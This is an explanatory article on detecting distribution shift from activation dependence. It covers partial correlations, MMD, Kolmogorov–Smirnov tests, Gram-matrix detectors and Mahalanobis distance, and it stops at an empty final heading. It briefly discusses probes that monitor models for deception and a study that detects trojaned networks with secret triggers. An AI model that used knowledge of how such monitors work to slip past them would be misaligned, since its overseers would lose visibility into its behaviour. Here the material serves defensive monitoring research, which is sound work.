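# Detecting distribution shift from the dependence structure of neural network activations

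## What is being monitored, and what does dependence mean?

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns an input into an output. An activation is the number that one unit inside the network produces for a given input or, in a language model, for a given token (a word or a piece of a word). A unit can be a neuron, a channel of an image network or one coordinate of a hidden vector. Activations vary from input to input, but they follow patterns over many inputs. One unit's activation may be high on about half of the inputs, and another's may tend to be high whenever the first one is. These patterns depend on both the network and the data, so they can change when the data change.

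Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of data used to build or validate a model and the distribution it now receives. When the shift unfolds over time in a deployed system, it is usually called drift. A model's measured accuracy holds only for data like those used to measure it, and the model normally gives no warning when the data change. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), a comparison of methods for detecting shift, notes that machine learning systems "tend to fail silently". One way to detect shift is to record activations in production and compare them with activations from trusted data. The comparison can cover only each unit's own values, or it can also include the relations among units, which correlations and graphs can describe.

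### Getting the activations out

In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every token has a running vector, called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its result. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a study of shortcuts in language models' answers to physics questions, describes a typical set-up in which the monitor takes the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its answer. The study's main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has 28 layers and a residual stream 3,584 numbers wide, so recording all layers at that one token would give 100,352 activations per prompt.

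The standard tool for recording activations is a forward hook, a function that PyTorch calls whenever a module runs and that can copy the module's output. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, point out that hooks only reach the boundaries between modules and can slow an optimised serving system considerably. Logging some quantities, such as the attention scores inside a fused attention kernel, requires modifying the kernel. The team's tool inserts a small copying operation into the model, puts the copies in a separate GPU buffer and moves them to the host computer in the background. They report a slowdown of 0.4% to 6.8% for offline batches and about 6% on average for moderate online traffic.

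Bandwidth between the GPU and the host is limited, so an operator who logs a lot must either make the model wait or skip some requests. For drift monitoring, skipping seems the better choice, since a sample of the traffic is enough as long as it is representative. If the logger skips requests mainly at busy hours, the log will over-represent quiet hours, which can look like drift or hide it.

A deployed model usually has fixed weights, so the same input should always give nearly the same activations. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran three language models under different batch sizes (how many requests the hardware processes together) and number formats. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size moved the activations at the prompt by about 1% of the vector's length. In 32-bit arithmetic, nearly all prompt vectors of two of the models stayed identical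 to the last bit. The batch-size change in bfloat16 also affected generated text. By the 20th generated token, the two runs had diverged to different tokens in 25% of cases, and from that point their activations belonged to different text. An operator would do well to record trusted and recent activations under the same serving configuration, and to prefer prompt tokens where there is a choice.

Khatri was interested in probes, small classifiers trained on activations to recognise one named property, such as deception. Companies already use probes to monitor for misuse. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes are attractive because they reuse the model's internal features and so avoid running a second language model over the text. Training a probe requires labelled examples of the property it should detect. A drift monitor can work from the same logs, but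 it looks for change rather than a named property, so it needs only a sample of activations from a trusted period or dataset.

### Comparing two windows

That trusted sample is the reference window, and the recent sample is the test window. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) defines the task for ordinary data features as deciding whether two windows come from the same distribution $P(x)$. The task has the same form for activations. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. We assume that both windows come from the same distribution, measure how different they are, and raise an alarm if a difference that large would occur by chance no more than a chosen fraction of the time, say 5%.

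Smaller windows let a drift detector react faster but make its estimates noisier. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, argue that drift detection is ill-posed because the drift a detector reports depends on where the data stream is cut. In their example, the mean of a Gaussian variable rises gradually, so cutting the stream in the middle means comparing two mixtures of distributions, neither of which is the distribution at the start or at the end. This objection seems weaker against a monitor with a fixed reference window. It may not be possible to say exactly when the drift began, but we can still ask whether this week's traffic differs from the data on which we validated the model. The length of the test window is still a judgement call.

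What can differ between the windows? Write $p(x, y)$ for the reference distribution of inputs $x$ together with their correct labels $y$, and $q(x, y)$ for the new one. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives compact definitions of the usual types of shift, and a spam filter makes them concrete:

- Covariate shift: the inputs change and the relation of input to label does not, so $q(x) \neq p(x)$ while $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$. People start to write longer emails, but what counts as spam stays the same.
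- Label shift, or prior probability shift: the label frequencies change and each class keeps its look, so $q(y) \neq p(y)$ while $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$. Spam goes from a tenth of all mail to a half.
- Concept shift: the relation itself changes and the inputs do not, so $q(y \mid x) \neq p(y \mid x)$ while $q(x) = p(x)$. The same newsletters arrive as before, but users now regard them as spam.

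(The literature on data streams has its own names. As the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes, a change in the inputs is "virtual" drift there and a change in the input-label relation is "real" drift. "Virtual" drift can do real damage.)

No statistic of a network's activations can detect a pure concept shift, in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changes but the distribution of inputs does not. With fixed weights, activations are a function of the input, so if the distribution of inputs stays the same, the distribution of activations does too, including every correlation and conditional relation among them. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) illustrates this limit on 1.37 million consumer loans. Solozobov ran four monitors that need no labels, altered only the relation between the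 loan data and the outcomes, and found a change of exactly zero on every monitor in every window. The set-up guarantees this result, so it is more a check than a discovery, but it does rule out getting around the limit by combining several label-free signals.

The input distribution can also shift without affecting the activations, because many different inputs may give the same values at the monitored units. Rabanser and colleagues note that, for compressed representations in general, one can always construct a shift in the inputs that leaves the representation unchanged. They suspect that such shifts are very rare unless someone is trying to cause them.

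A window of inputs can reveal a shift that is not visible in any single input, as label shift shows. When spam rises from a tenth of the mail to half, each email is still an ordinary example of spam or normal mail, and only the mixture is new. Detecting shift in a population is thus a different task from detecting an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, a single input unlike those of the reference distribution. In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) tested whether single-input methods could also detect population shift, by scoring every input in a window and comparing the scores with those of the reference data. They found that the single-input methods that need little enough computation for this can fail to detect changes in the population.

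Correlation is also a property of a population, so estimating how units vary together takes a window of emails rather than one. After estimating the correlations from the reference window, an operator can check whether a single new input's activations are consistent with them.

### A chain of three units

The marginal distribution of a unit is the distribution of its activation, ignoring all other units. The covariance of two units is the average product of their deviations from their means. Their correlation is the covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, so it lies between −1 and 1. The covariance matrix is the table of all variances and pairwise covariances.

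Take three units whose activations are jointly Gaussian (normally distributed), each with mean 0 and variance 1. Unit 2 equals 0.8 times unit 1 plus independent noise, and unit 3 equals 0.8 times unit 2 plus fresh noise. The units form a chain, 1–2–3. Neighbours have a correlation of 0.8, and the two ends have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Since all variances are 1, the covariance matrix is also the table of correlations:

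$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0.64 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.64 & 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Units 1 and 3 have a high correlation of 0.64, but they are connected only through unit 2. Partial correlation shows this by measuring the correlation that remains between two units after removing the linear effect of the other monitored units. The best linear prediction of unit 1 or unit 3 from unit 2 is 0.8 times unit 2. Subtracting these predictions leaves two remainders, each with variance 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. Their covariance is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0, so the partial correlation of units 1 and 3 given unit 2 is zero.

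With thousands of units, nobody wants to do this pair by pair. Fortunately the inverse of the covariance matrix, known as the precision matrix (or concentration matrix), contains all the partial correlations at once. If $K = \Sigma^{-1}$, then the partial correlation of units $i$ and $j$ given all the others is

$$r_{ij \mid \text{rest}} = -\frac{K_{ij}}{\sqrt{K_{ii} K_{jj}}}$$

as Ambroise, Chiquet and Matias (2008) set out in *Inferring sparse Gaussian graphical models with latent structure*. For the chain,

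$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 2.78 & -2.22 & 0 \\ -2.22 & 4.56 & -2.22 \\ 0 & -2.22 & 2.78 \end{pmatrix}$$

The zero in the corner represents the missing link between units 1 and 3. For units 1 and 2, the formula gives 2.22 / √(2.78 × 4.56), or about 0.62. The reciprocal of unit 1's diagonal entry, 1/2.78 = 0.36, is the variance that remains in unit 1 once the other two are known. The matrix also gives the regression coefficients. In a regression of unit $i$ on all the others, the coefficient of unit $j$ is $-K_{ij}/K_{ii}$ (Waldorp and Marsman, 2020, *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model*). For unit 1, the coefficients are 0.8 on unit 2 and 0 on unit 3.

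Two units are conditionally independent if they carry no information about each other once the other monitored units are known. For Gaussian variables, this happens exactly when their entry in the precision matrix is zero, a result that Ambroise and colleagues trace to the statistician Arthur Dempster in 1972. Outside the Gaussian case, a zero means only that the two units have no linear relation once the others are accounted for. A dependence graph has a node for each unit and an edge between each pair of conditionally dependent units. A Gaussian graphical model is a multivariate normal distribution whose conditional dependencies are represented by such a graph. In the example, the graph has edges 1–2 and 2–3 but no edge 1–3.

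If the data shift so that the correlation between units 1 and 3 rises from 0.64 to 0.8 while the other parameters stay the same, each unit still has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Checking the units one at a time will therefore not reveal the shift. But the remainders of units 1 and 3 now have a covariance of 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16. Dividing this by their variance of 0.36 gives a partial correlation of about 0.44, so the graph now has an edge between units 1 and 3.

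The partial correlation of units 1 and 2 has also dropped, from 0.62 to 0.44, even though their ordinary correlation is still 0.8. It dropped because unit 3 now supplies some of the information about unit 1 that used to come only from unit 2. A partial correlation depends on the whole set of monitored units, so it can change even when the pair itself does not.

For the same reason, whether two units have an edge depends on which other units are monitored. If an operator had logged only units 1 and 3 of the original chain, there would have been nothing to condition on, and the two would have had an edge with a weight of 0.64. Waldorp and Marsman prove that if a single unobserved variable drives all the observed ones, every observed variable has an edge to every other. In a language model, the language or topic of the prompt could be such a variable. So an edge between two units shows that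 the other monitored units do not account for their relation, but it does not show that one acts on the other inside the network.

### Sparse autoencoder latents as units

The coordinates of a hidden vector are often hard to interpret, and an alarm about coordinates 212 and 3,077 would not tell an operator much. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers a different set of units. It is an auxiliary network that rewrites a hidden vector as a few active features out of many, and each of the features is a latent. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) writes the computation in two lines:

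$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the hidden vector, $f(x)$ is a much longer list of latents, which are nonnegative and mostly zero, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$ from that list. The function $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity that sets small values to zero. Training rewards a good reconstruction from few active latents. Researchers commonly interpret the latents as features that the model uses, although this interpretation fits some latents better than others.

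Ready-made SAEs are available for some open models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released them for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. A drawback of using latents is that there are so many of them. For the older Gemma-2-2B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports 425,984 latents across 26 layers with the smaller SAE size (about 16,000 latents per layer), compared with 239,616 neurons in the model's MLP blocks. The latents in a single layer form about 134 million pairs. Most latents are also inactive on most inputs, so their distributions are far from the bell curves of the three-unit example.

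### From single units to graphs

The simplest monitor tests each unit separately. A common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between a unit's cumulative distributions in the reference and test windows. With many units, some gaps will be large by chance, so Rabanser and colleagues apply the Bonferroni correction. For $m$ units and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, a unit is flagged only if its p-value is below 5% divided by $m$. Such tests take little compute and are easy to explain, but they would miss the shift in the chain however much data they had, since no marginal distribution has changed. Hinder, Jakob and Hammer (2020), in *Analysis of Drifting Features*, give a more extreme example with two variables. One cluster of points at (−1, −1) and another at (1, 1) move to (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The correlation between the variables changes from positive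 to negative, but each variable's own distribution stays the same.

A monitor of correlations or covariances would catch both cases. The simplest version computes the correlation matrix in each window and measures the size of the difference between windows. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) does this for tables of numeric variables (not activations), using the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For the three units, only the 1–3 correlation changes, by 0.16, and it appears twice in the matrix, so the norm is about 0.23. Real activations produce a large matrix. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026), which analyses the internal organisation of language models and does not monitor drift, computes correlations among 4,096 units from 1,000 samples. This gives 8.4 million distinct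 pairs, each estimated with some noise.

The same study builds a graph from each unit's 20 strongest correlations. This correlation graph is different from a dependence graph. In the original chain, a correlation graph could easily connect units 1 and 3, whose correlation is 0.64, but the dependence graph has no edge between them.

Comparing dependence graphs is the most ambitious option, and it may make a change easier to locate. It can't add information, because the covariance matrix and its inverse, the precision matrix, each determine the other, as Waldorp and Marsman stress. Suppose that in the original chain only the link between units 1 and 2 tightens, from 0.8 to 0.9. The correlation of units 1 and 3 then rises as well, from 0.64 to 0.72, so two pairs change in the correlation table. In the precision matrix, the only off-diagonal entry that changes is the one for units 1 and 2, and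 the graph keeps the same edges. But when the 1–3 correlation alone rose to 0.8, only one pair changed in the correlation table, while every entry of the precision matrix changed. Which description is simpler therefore depends on the kinds of change that occur in real activations, which is an empirical question.

The graph is also much harder to obtain. With 1,000 samples of 4,096 units, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse, which the formula for partial correlations requires. To estimate the graph, an analyst has to add an assumption, usually that most pairs of units have no edge.

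## What do dependence statistics catch that unit-by-unit tests miss?

Tests that examine units one at a time cannot detect a shift that leaves every marginal distribution unchanged, as in the chain of three units. Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022) show this with two Gaussian variables in *Explanation Shift*. They drew 50,000 samples with the variables independent and another 50,000 with a correlation of 0.2. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the two variables found no evidence of a change, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.60. With that many samples, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.004, so computing the correlation in each set would have revealed the shift.

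Mathematically, a shift can change the dependence between units without changing the distribution of any single unit, so unit-by-unit tests would miss it. It is an empirical question how often real shifts are of this kind, and whether a test of the joint distribution can find them without constant false alarms.

### One unit at a time, or whole vectors

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for a single unit measures the largest gap between its cumulative distributions in the two windows. With 1,000 inputs in each window, the test rejects at the 5% level when this gap exceeds about 0.061. If the operator monitors 3,584 units, the Bonferroni correction lowers the p-value threshold from 0.05 to about 0.000014, and the gap must then exceed about 0.109. Although there are 3,584 times as many tests, about 3.2 times as many inputs would bring the required gap back to 0.061. The correction is valid however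 the units depend on one another, which is why Rabanser and colleagues chose it.

A joint test compares whole vectors of activations. A common one is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures whether vectors from the same window resemble each other more than vectors from different windows do. The measure of resemblance is a kernel, usually $k(x, x') = e^{-\lVert x - x' \rVert^2 / \sigma}$, which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. With $x, x'$ from the reference window and $y, y'$ from the test window,

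$$\text{MMD}^2 = \text{avg}\, k(x, x') + \text{avg}\, k(y, y') - 2\, \text{avg}\, k(x, y)$$

To get a p-value, we pool the two windows, split the pool at random many times, and count how often a random split gives a value at least as large as the real split does.

A two-cluster example from Hinder and colleagues shows why MMD responds to dependence. The clusters start at two opposite corners of a square with sides of length 2 and move to the other two corners. Within a window, half of the pairs of points coincide and half are at opposite corners, so with $\sigma = 4$ their average similarity is 0.57. Points from different windows are always at adjacent corners and have a similarity of 0.37. The squared MMD is therefore 2 × 0.57 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.40, whereas it would be zero for identical distributions.

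### Evidence from streams and simulations

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of test on 20 public streams of synthetic tabular data, drawn from five families. In every stream, the distribution of the features stays fixed while the rule that links features to a class label changes. The study compared the first half of each stream with the second and measured recall, the share of streams in which a test detected the change.

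| Test | SEA | SINE | STAGGER | MIXED | Random Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint tests (MMD and random projections) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov per column, Bonferroni | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Other marginal tests | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

(The projection tests compare the windows along random weighted sums of the columns. The 100% for marginal tests on Random Tree comes from a fault in the stream generator, which rescales the label column when the rule changes.)

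Pullu and colleagues included the class label in the vectors they compared, which weakens their evidence for joint tests. The per-column test detected the change in three families, and since no feature column had changed, it must have detected a change in the label. Those families therefore tell us little about dependence. SINE and MIXED are better evidence, although Pullu and colleagues caution that even there the joint tests may have responded to the label's own distribution. They would need to rerun the tests with and without the label to find out.

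These streams contain only concept shift, so a monitor that sees activations but not labels would detect nothing on them, even with the model's own predictions added to the vector. The study therefore supports the principle that joint tests can detect changes that per-column tests miss, but it is not evidence about activations. For changes among the features themselves, the team cites controlled experiments in the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*. When only the correlation between features changed in those experiments, per-feature Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests did little better than chance, and kernel tests did better.

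Tan and colleagues simulated both kinds of shift without labels. They generated 100 independent Gaussian features, then either raised every mean slightly or gave every pair of features a small correlation. In one experiment, each window held 5,000 samples. To save time, they used batches of 100 to compute MMD and to estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability densities differ. The table gives the share of shifts that each test missed. All three tests had a false-alarm rate between 4% and 7%.

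| Test | Means up by 0.02 | Means up by 0.04 | Correlations of 0.05 | Correlations of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Bonferroni | 48% | 0% | 95% | 95% |
| MMD, batched | 88% | 17% | 79% | 23% |
| KL divergence, batched | 98% | 93% | 30% | 0% |

A 95% miss rate is what we'd expect from a test that has a 5% false-alarm rate and no information about the shift. For shifts in the means, though, the simple per-feature test was the best of the three.

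The small correlations in this simulation together produce a large shift. If the 100 features are independent, their sum has a variance of 100, but a correlation of 0.05 between every pair raises it to 595. A change spread over all pairs adds up along one direction, where a joint test can find it. A change of 0.05 in a single pair would be far harder to detect.

### Why single-unit tests often do as well

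*Failing Loudly* (2018) seems to contradict all this. Rabanser and colleagues applied noise, rotations, adversarial changes and the removal of a class to the small-image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. They were surprised to find that many single-variable tests with a Bonferroni correction did about as well as MMD. On raw pixels with 1,000 test images, the single-variable tests detected 54% of the shifts and MMD detected 55%. The best result at that sample size, 70%, came from single-variable tests on a trained classifier's output probabilities. MMD detected 50% on those outputs, and its best result on any representation was 61%. The finding seems solid, since Pullu and colleagues reran part of the benchmark and their detection rates differed from the published ones by only 3 to 5 percentage points on average.

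Both findings can hold because Rabanser and colleagues did not design their shifts to preserve the marginals. Noise and rotation change the distributions of many individual pixels, and tests of the marginals measure those changes directly. A joint test checks for any difference between high-dimensional distributions, and kernel tests are known to lose power as the number of dimensions grows. The simulated shifts in the means show the same pattern.

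Whether one-variable tests detect a change in correlation also depends on which variables they test. Mougan and colleagues trained a model to predict the product of their two Gaussian variables and computed each variable's Shapley values, which measure how much that variable contributed to each prediction. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on each variable's Shapley values separately gave p-values below $10^{-147}$. A Shapley value here depends on both variables, so its marginal distribution changes when their correlation does.

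Each unit in a network is a function of many earlier variables, so a change in dependence at one layer can change a marginal at the next. For example, if a unit adds two units from the layer before, each with variance 1, and their correlation rises from 0 to 0.2, the variance of the sum rises from 2 to 2.4. This may partly explain why single-variable tests did so well on classifier outputs. It also suggests that shifts rarely preserve every marginal across many layers, although a monitor that tests the marginals of only one layer could still miss a shift that changes only the dependence there.

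### False alarms

Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, warns that tests of covariance are so sensitive that they easily produce false positives. *Explanation Shift* (2023), a follow-up to the Shapley-value paper, contains the same warning but no measurement to support it. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2022) encountered the problem in *Online Changepoint Detection on a Budget*, where they fitted a multivariate normal distribution with a full covariance matrix to a data stream to detect changes in covariance as well as in means. They switched to a simpler model after observing "excessive false positives", but do not report how many.

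The evidence is thin, but arithmetic shows how the problem can arise. With 3,584 independent units and 1,000 inputs per window, the estimated correlation for any one pair of units typically differs between windows by about 0.045 by chance. Among the 6.4 million pairs, the largest chance difference will be around 0.23, which is more than the real change of 0.16 in the three-unit chain. An alarm set to trigger when any correlation moved by 0.2 would go off in practically every window.

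The operator can prevent this by setting the threshold based on how much trusted windows differ from one another, but small changes in single pairs of units then go undetected.

Single-unit tests can raise false alarms too. Pullu and colleagues also worked with a Trendyol table of 137.5 million rows, where they changed an artificial label but not the features. The per-column Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm at every position in the stream, before and after the change, because of two identifier columns. The reference and test samples came from different parts of the table, which produced a gap of about 0.20 in those columns, while the altered label produced a gap of only 0.06. Exact MMD on small subsamples did little better, raising false alarms at 98% of the unaltered positions.

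A faster approximation of MMD worked much better once the team had set its threshold using 29 positions from before the change. It detected 80% of the positions with strong changes, averaged over four patterns of drift. It gave false alarms at about 3% of the unaltered positions, which slightly understates the false alarm rate because the team had also used some of those positions to set the threshold. It detected nothing when the alteration flipped fewer than 0.6% of the labels.

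### What correlations miss

Correlations and covariances are second-order statistics, meaning they depend only on averages of single variables and of products of two. Some changes in dependence don't affect these averages. For example, three on/off units might at first behave like independent fair coin flips. After a shift, units 1 and 2 still do, but unit 3 is on if exactly one of them is on, and off otherwise. Any two units now determine the third, but each unit is still on half the time and each pair is still independent, so the covariance matrix and its inverse, the precision matrix, are unchanged.

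The shape of a cloud of points can also change without changing its mean or covariance. Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, compares filled balls with hollow shells. In two dimensions, points spread evenly over a disc of radius 1 have the same mean and covariance as points on a circle of radius 0.71. A single-unit test would do better than a covariance test here, since the cumulative distributions of each coordinate differ by up to 0.09. Mardia's kurtosis, a fourth-order statistic that gives extra weight to points far from the centre, also separates the two: it is 5.33 for the disc and 4 for the circle. But Kaleche also constructs a thick ring that matches the disc in its mean, covariance and all fourth-order averages, so using higher-order statistics still leaves some changes in shape undetected.

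Persistent homology describes the shape of a cloud more directly. It draws a ball around each point, lets the balls grow, and records the radii at which separate clusters merge and holes open or close. In a study for a workshop at the 2026 ICML conference, Yang, in *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams*, tested it on streams of embeddings, the vectors with which a language model represents whole texts. Yang compared eight topological features with six conventional detectors, on two datasets and two embedding models. There were three kinds of drift, designed to reduce the advantage of conventional detectors:

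- Geometric reorganization changed the arrangement of the embeddings and kept their centroid, or mean vector, exactly where it was. The best topological feature, based on the radii at which clusters merge, had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.782 for MMD, the best conventional detector. (AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one, and 0.5 is chance.)
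- Subtopic reweighting changed how common each subtopic was and kept the centroid roughly in place. The conventional detectors did better here.
- Style perturbation changed how the texts were written. Every method had only moderate power.

Yang controlled the centroid rather than the covariance, so the experiment doesn't isolate what second-order statistics miss. It shows that MMD can perform worse than a more specialised statistic on a finite window, even though in principle it responds to any difference between distributions. The bandwidth may be part of the reason. In Kaleche's experiments on embedding streams, MMD worked best when the bandwidth was close to the size of the structure that had changed, with a median ratio of 1.12 over 26 measurements. Kaleche also found that wherever persistent homology worked, kurtosis worked at least as well and took less than a hundredth of the computing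 time. Kaleche's paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and the two studies altered their embeddings in different ways, so they don't settle which method is better. Still, it makes sense to try MMD with several bandwidths before using topological methods.

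## How do existing detectors use correlations among activations?

Several published detectors use pairwise statistics of activations. Most flag individual OOD inputs, and few compare one window of inputs with another. Some store a range of normal values for every pair of units, some measure distances under a covariance matrix estimated once, and some estimate a new covariance matrix from recent data.

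### Gram matrices of image channels

Estimating a correlation normally takes many inputs, but a convolutional image network can provide many observations from a single image, because each channel computes the same feature at every position. On a 32 × 32 grid, one image gives 1,024 joint observations of the channels in a layer. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2019) presents a detector based on this approach.

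The activations of a layer form a matrix $F$ with one row per channel and one column per position, and the Gram matrix is $G = FF^\top$. Its entry for channels $i$ and $j$ is the sum, over all positions, of the product of their activations. For example, if channel 1 has the activations 2, 0, 2, 0 at four positions and channel 2 has 1, 0, 1, 0, the entry for the pair is 4. If channel 2 has 0, 1, 0, 1 instead, the entry is 0. The diagonal entries, which are each channel's own sum of squares, are 8 and 2 in both cases. Sastry and Oore call the entries feature correlations, but they don't subtract means or divide by standard deviations, so an entry also grows when both channels are more active.

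The detector works in five steps:

1. For each order $p$ from 1 to 10, raise every activation to the power $p$, compute the Gram matrix, and take the $p$-th root of each entry: $G^p = (F^p F^{p\top})^{1/p}$. High orders give more weight to strong activations. A thousand positions with a product of 0.01 add up to 10 at order 1 but only about 0.02 at order 10, while a single position with a product of 10 gives 10 at both orders.
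2. For every class, layer, order and entry, store the smallest and largest value over the training images that the network assigns to that class.
3. For a new image, take the class that the network predicts and measure how far each entry lies outside that class's range, as a fraction of the bound it crosses. If the range is 2 to 10, a value of 12 has a deviation of 0.2, a value of 1 has a deviation of 0.5, and anything inside the range has a deviation of 0.
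4. Add up the deviations in each layer to get $\delta_l$, divide by the layer's average deviation on held-out normal images, and sum over the layers: $\Delta = \sum_l \delta_l / \mathbb{E}[\delta_l]$.
5. Flag the image if $\Delta$ exceeds the 95th percentile for normal test images, which gives a false-alarm rate of 5%.

For a layer with 512 channels, the Gram matrix of each order has 131,328 distinct entries. To save time, Sastry and Oore used the sum of each row instead of the individual entries, which changed the results by less than 0.5%.

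The table shows the share of OOD images that each of three detectors caught for a ResNet image classifier at a 5% false-alarm rate. The softmax detector uses only the network's highest class probability. The Mahalanobis detector measures distances under a covariance matrix. It had an advantage because its settings were tuned on samples of the OOD images, whereas the Gram detector needs no OOD images.

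| Network's training images | OOD images | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (scenes) | 49.8% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 50.5% | 87.8% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 33.3% | 41.6% | 32.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN (scenes) | 18.8% | 90.9% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN (house numbers) | 20.3% | 91.9% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 19.1% | 20.2% | 12.2% |

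Sastry and Oore report 15 wins and 6 ties for their Gram detector over 24 combinations of network, training data and clearly different OOD data. But the detector does poorly when the OOD images resemble the training images. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both contain small photographs of everyday things, but with different classes. When one was the training data and the other the OOD data, the detector did no better than the softmax probability in one direction and worse in the other.

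This may be because the detector relies mostly on texture. Sastry and Oore found that early layers, which respond to fine patterns, were much more informative than late ones, and the two CIFAR datasets have similar fine patterns. The LSUN images in the table had also been shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, which alters fine texture. When the images were cropped to that size instead, the detection rate for the CIFAR-100 network fell from 96.6% to 64.8%.

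A detector that is weak on single images can still be useful when applied to a window of many images. Suppose a tenth of the traffic to the CIFAR-10 network changes to CIFAR-100 images. The share of flagged images rises from 5% to about 7.8%. In a window of 1,000 images, that means 78 flags instead of 50, which is about four standard deviations above normal. Counting flags would not reveal label shift, though, because no single image is unusual under label shift.

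Sastry and Oore ran the detector with only the diagonal entries, which describe one channel each, and with only the off-diagonal entries, which describe pairs of channels. Averaged over the clearly different datasets, the detection rate was 95.4% with the diagonal entries, 95.6% with the off-diagonal entries, and 95.7% with both. So the pairwise statistics added almost nothing to the single-channel ones. Similarly, single-unit tests for shift often matched joint tests.

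Pairs helped more when Sastry and Oore scored each entry by its squared distance from the class mean, divided by its variance, instead of by the range. Single channels then averaged 86.6% and pairs 90.1%, and pairs did significantly better in 19 of 28 cases. But both versions did worse than the version with ranges, so this is a weak argument for storing the pairs.

### Graphs built from activations

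In *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* (2021), Zheng and colleagues tried to identify trojaned networks, which an attacker has trained to misbehave when a secret trigger appears in the input. They built a graph from the correlations between neurons over a set of inputs and described it with persistent homology. In trojaned networks, they found unusually strong links between early and late layers. Their graph measures statistical dependence, but they used it to compare different networks, whereas a drift monitor compares different data in the same network.

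MAGDiff, a detector of covariate shift, and Topological Uncertainty, a method for flagging unusual inputs, also use "activation graphs", but these graphs do not measure dependence between activations. Each graph comes from a single input. The edge from unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer has the value $W_{ij} x_i$, where $W_{ij}$ is the fixed weight between the two units and $x_i$ is the activation of unit $i$. The edge value therefore does not depend on the activation of unit $j$.

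Over a window of inputs, the distribution of such an edge is therefore the marginal distribution of unit $i$, rescaled. A shift that changes only correlations leaves the distribution of every edge unchanged. A summary of the whole graph could still change because it combines many units, so these methods may react to some changes in dependence. But a strong edge in an activation graph means that a unit is active and has a large weight, which doesn't imply that two units vary together.

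### Distance under a fixed covariance

The Mahalanobis distance is the most common way to use a covariance matrix for detection. It measures how far an activation vector $z$ lies from the reference mean $\mu$, given the reference covariance $\Sigma$:

$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)}$$

The matrix in the middle is the precision matrix $K$. In the original chain of three units, one input might have activations (1, 1, 1) and another (1, −1, 1). Every unit is one standard deviation from its mean in both cases, so no test of single units can distinguish them. Their Mahalanobis distances are 1.1 and 4.4. The second is much larger because neighbouring units have a correlation of 0.8, so they rarely have opposite signs.

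The Mahalanobis distance can thus flag a single input, but because it uses a fixed covariance matrix, it does not itself test whether the covariance has changed. If the means stay the same and the test window has covariance $S$, the average squared distance over that window is

$$\text{avg}\, d^2 = \sum_{i,j} K_{ij} S_{ij}$$

For data like the reference data, the average squared distance equals the number of units, here 3. If the correlation between units 1 and 3 rises from 0.64 to 0.8, as in the earlier example, the average stays exactly 3 because the precision entry $K_{13}$ is zero. The individual distances spread out a little, but the share above the reference distribution's 95th percentile rises only from 5% to just under 6%.

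Other changes have larger effects, but they can lower the average squared distance as well as raise it. If unit 1 becomes independent of the other two, the average rises from 3 to about 6.6, and an alarm on large distances would probably go off. If the correlation between units 1 and 2 rises from 0.8 to 0.9, with the rest of the chain as before, the average falls to about 2.6. The inputs then seem more normal than the reference data, and an alarm that responds only to large distances would miss the change.

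### A monitor for deepfake-speech detectors

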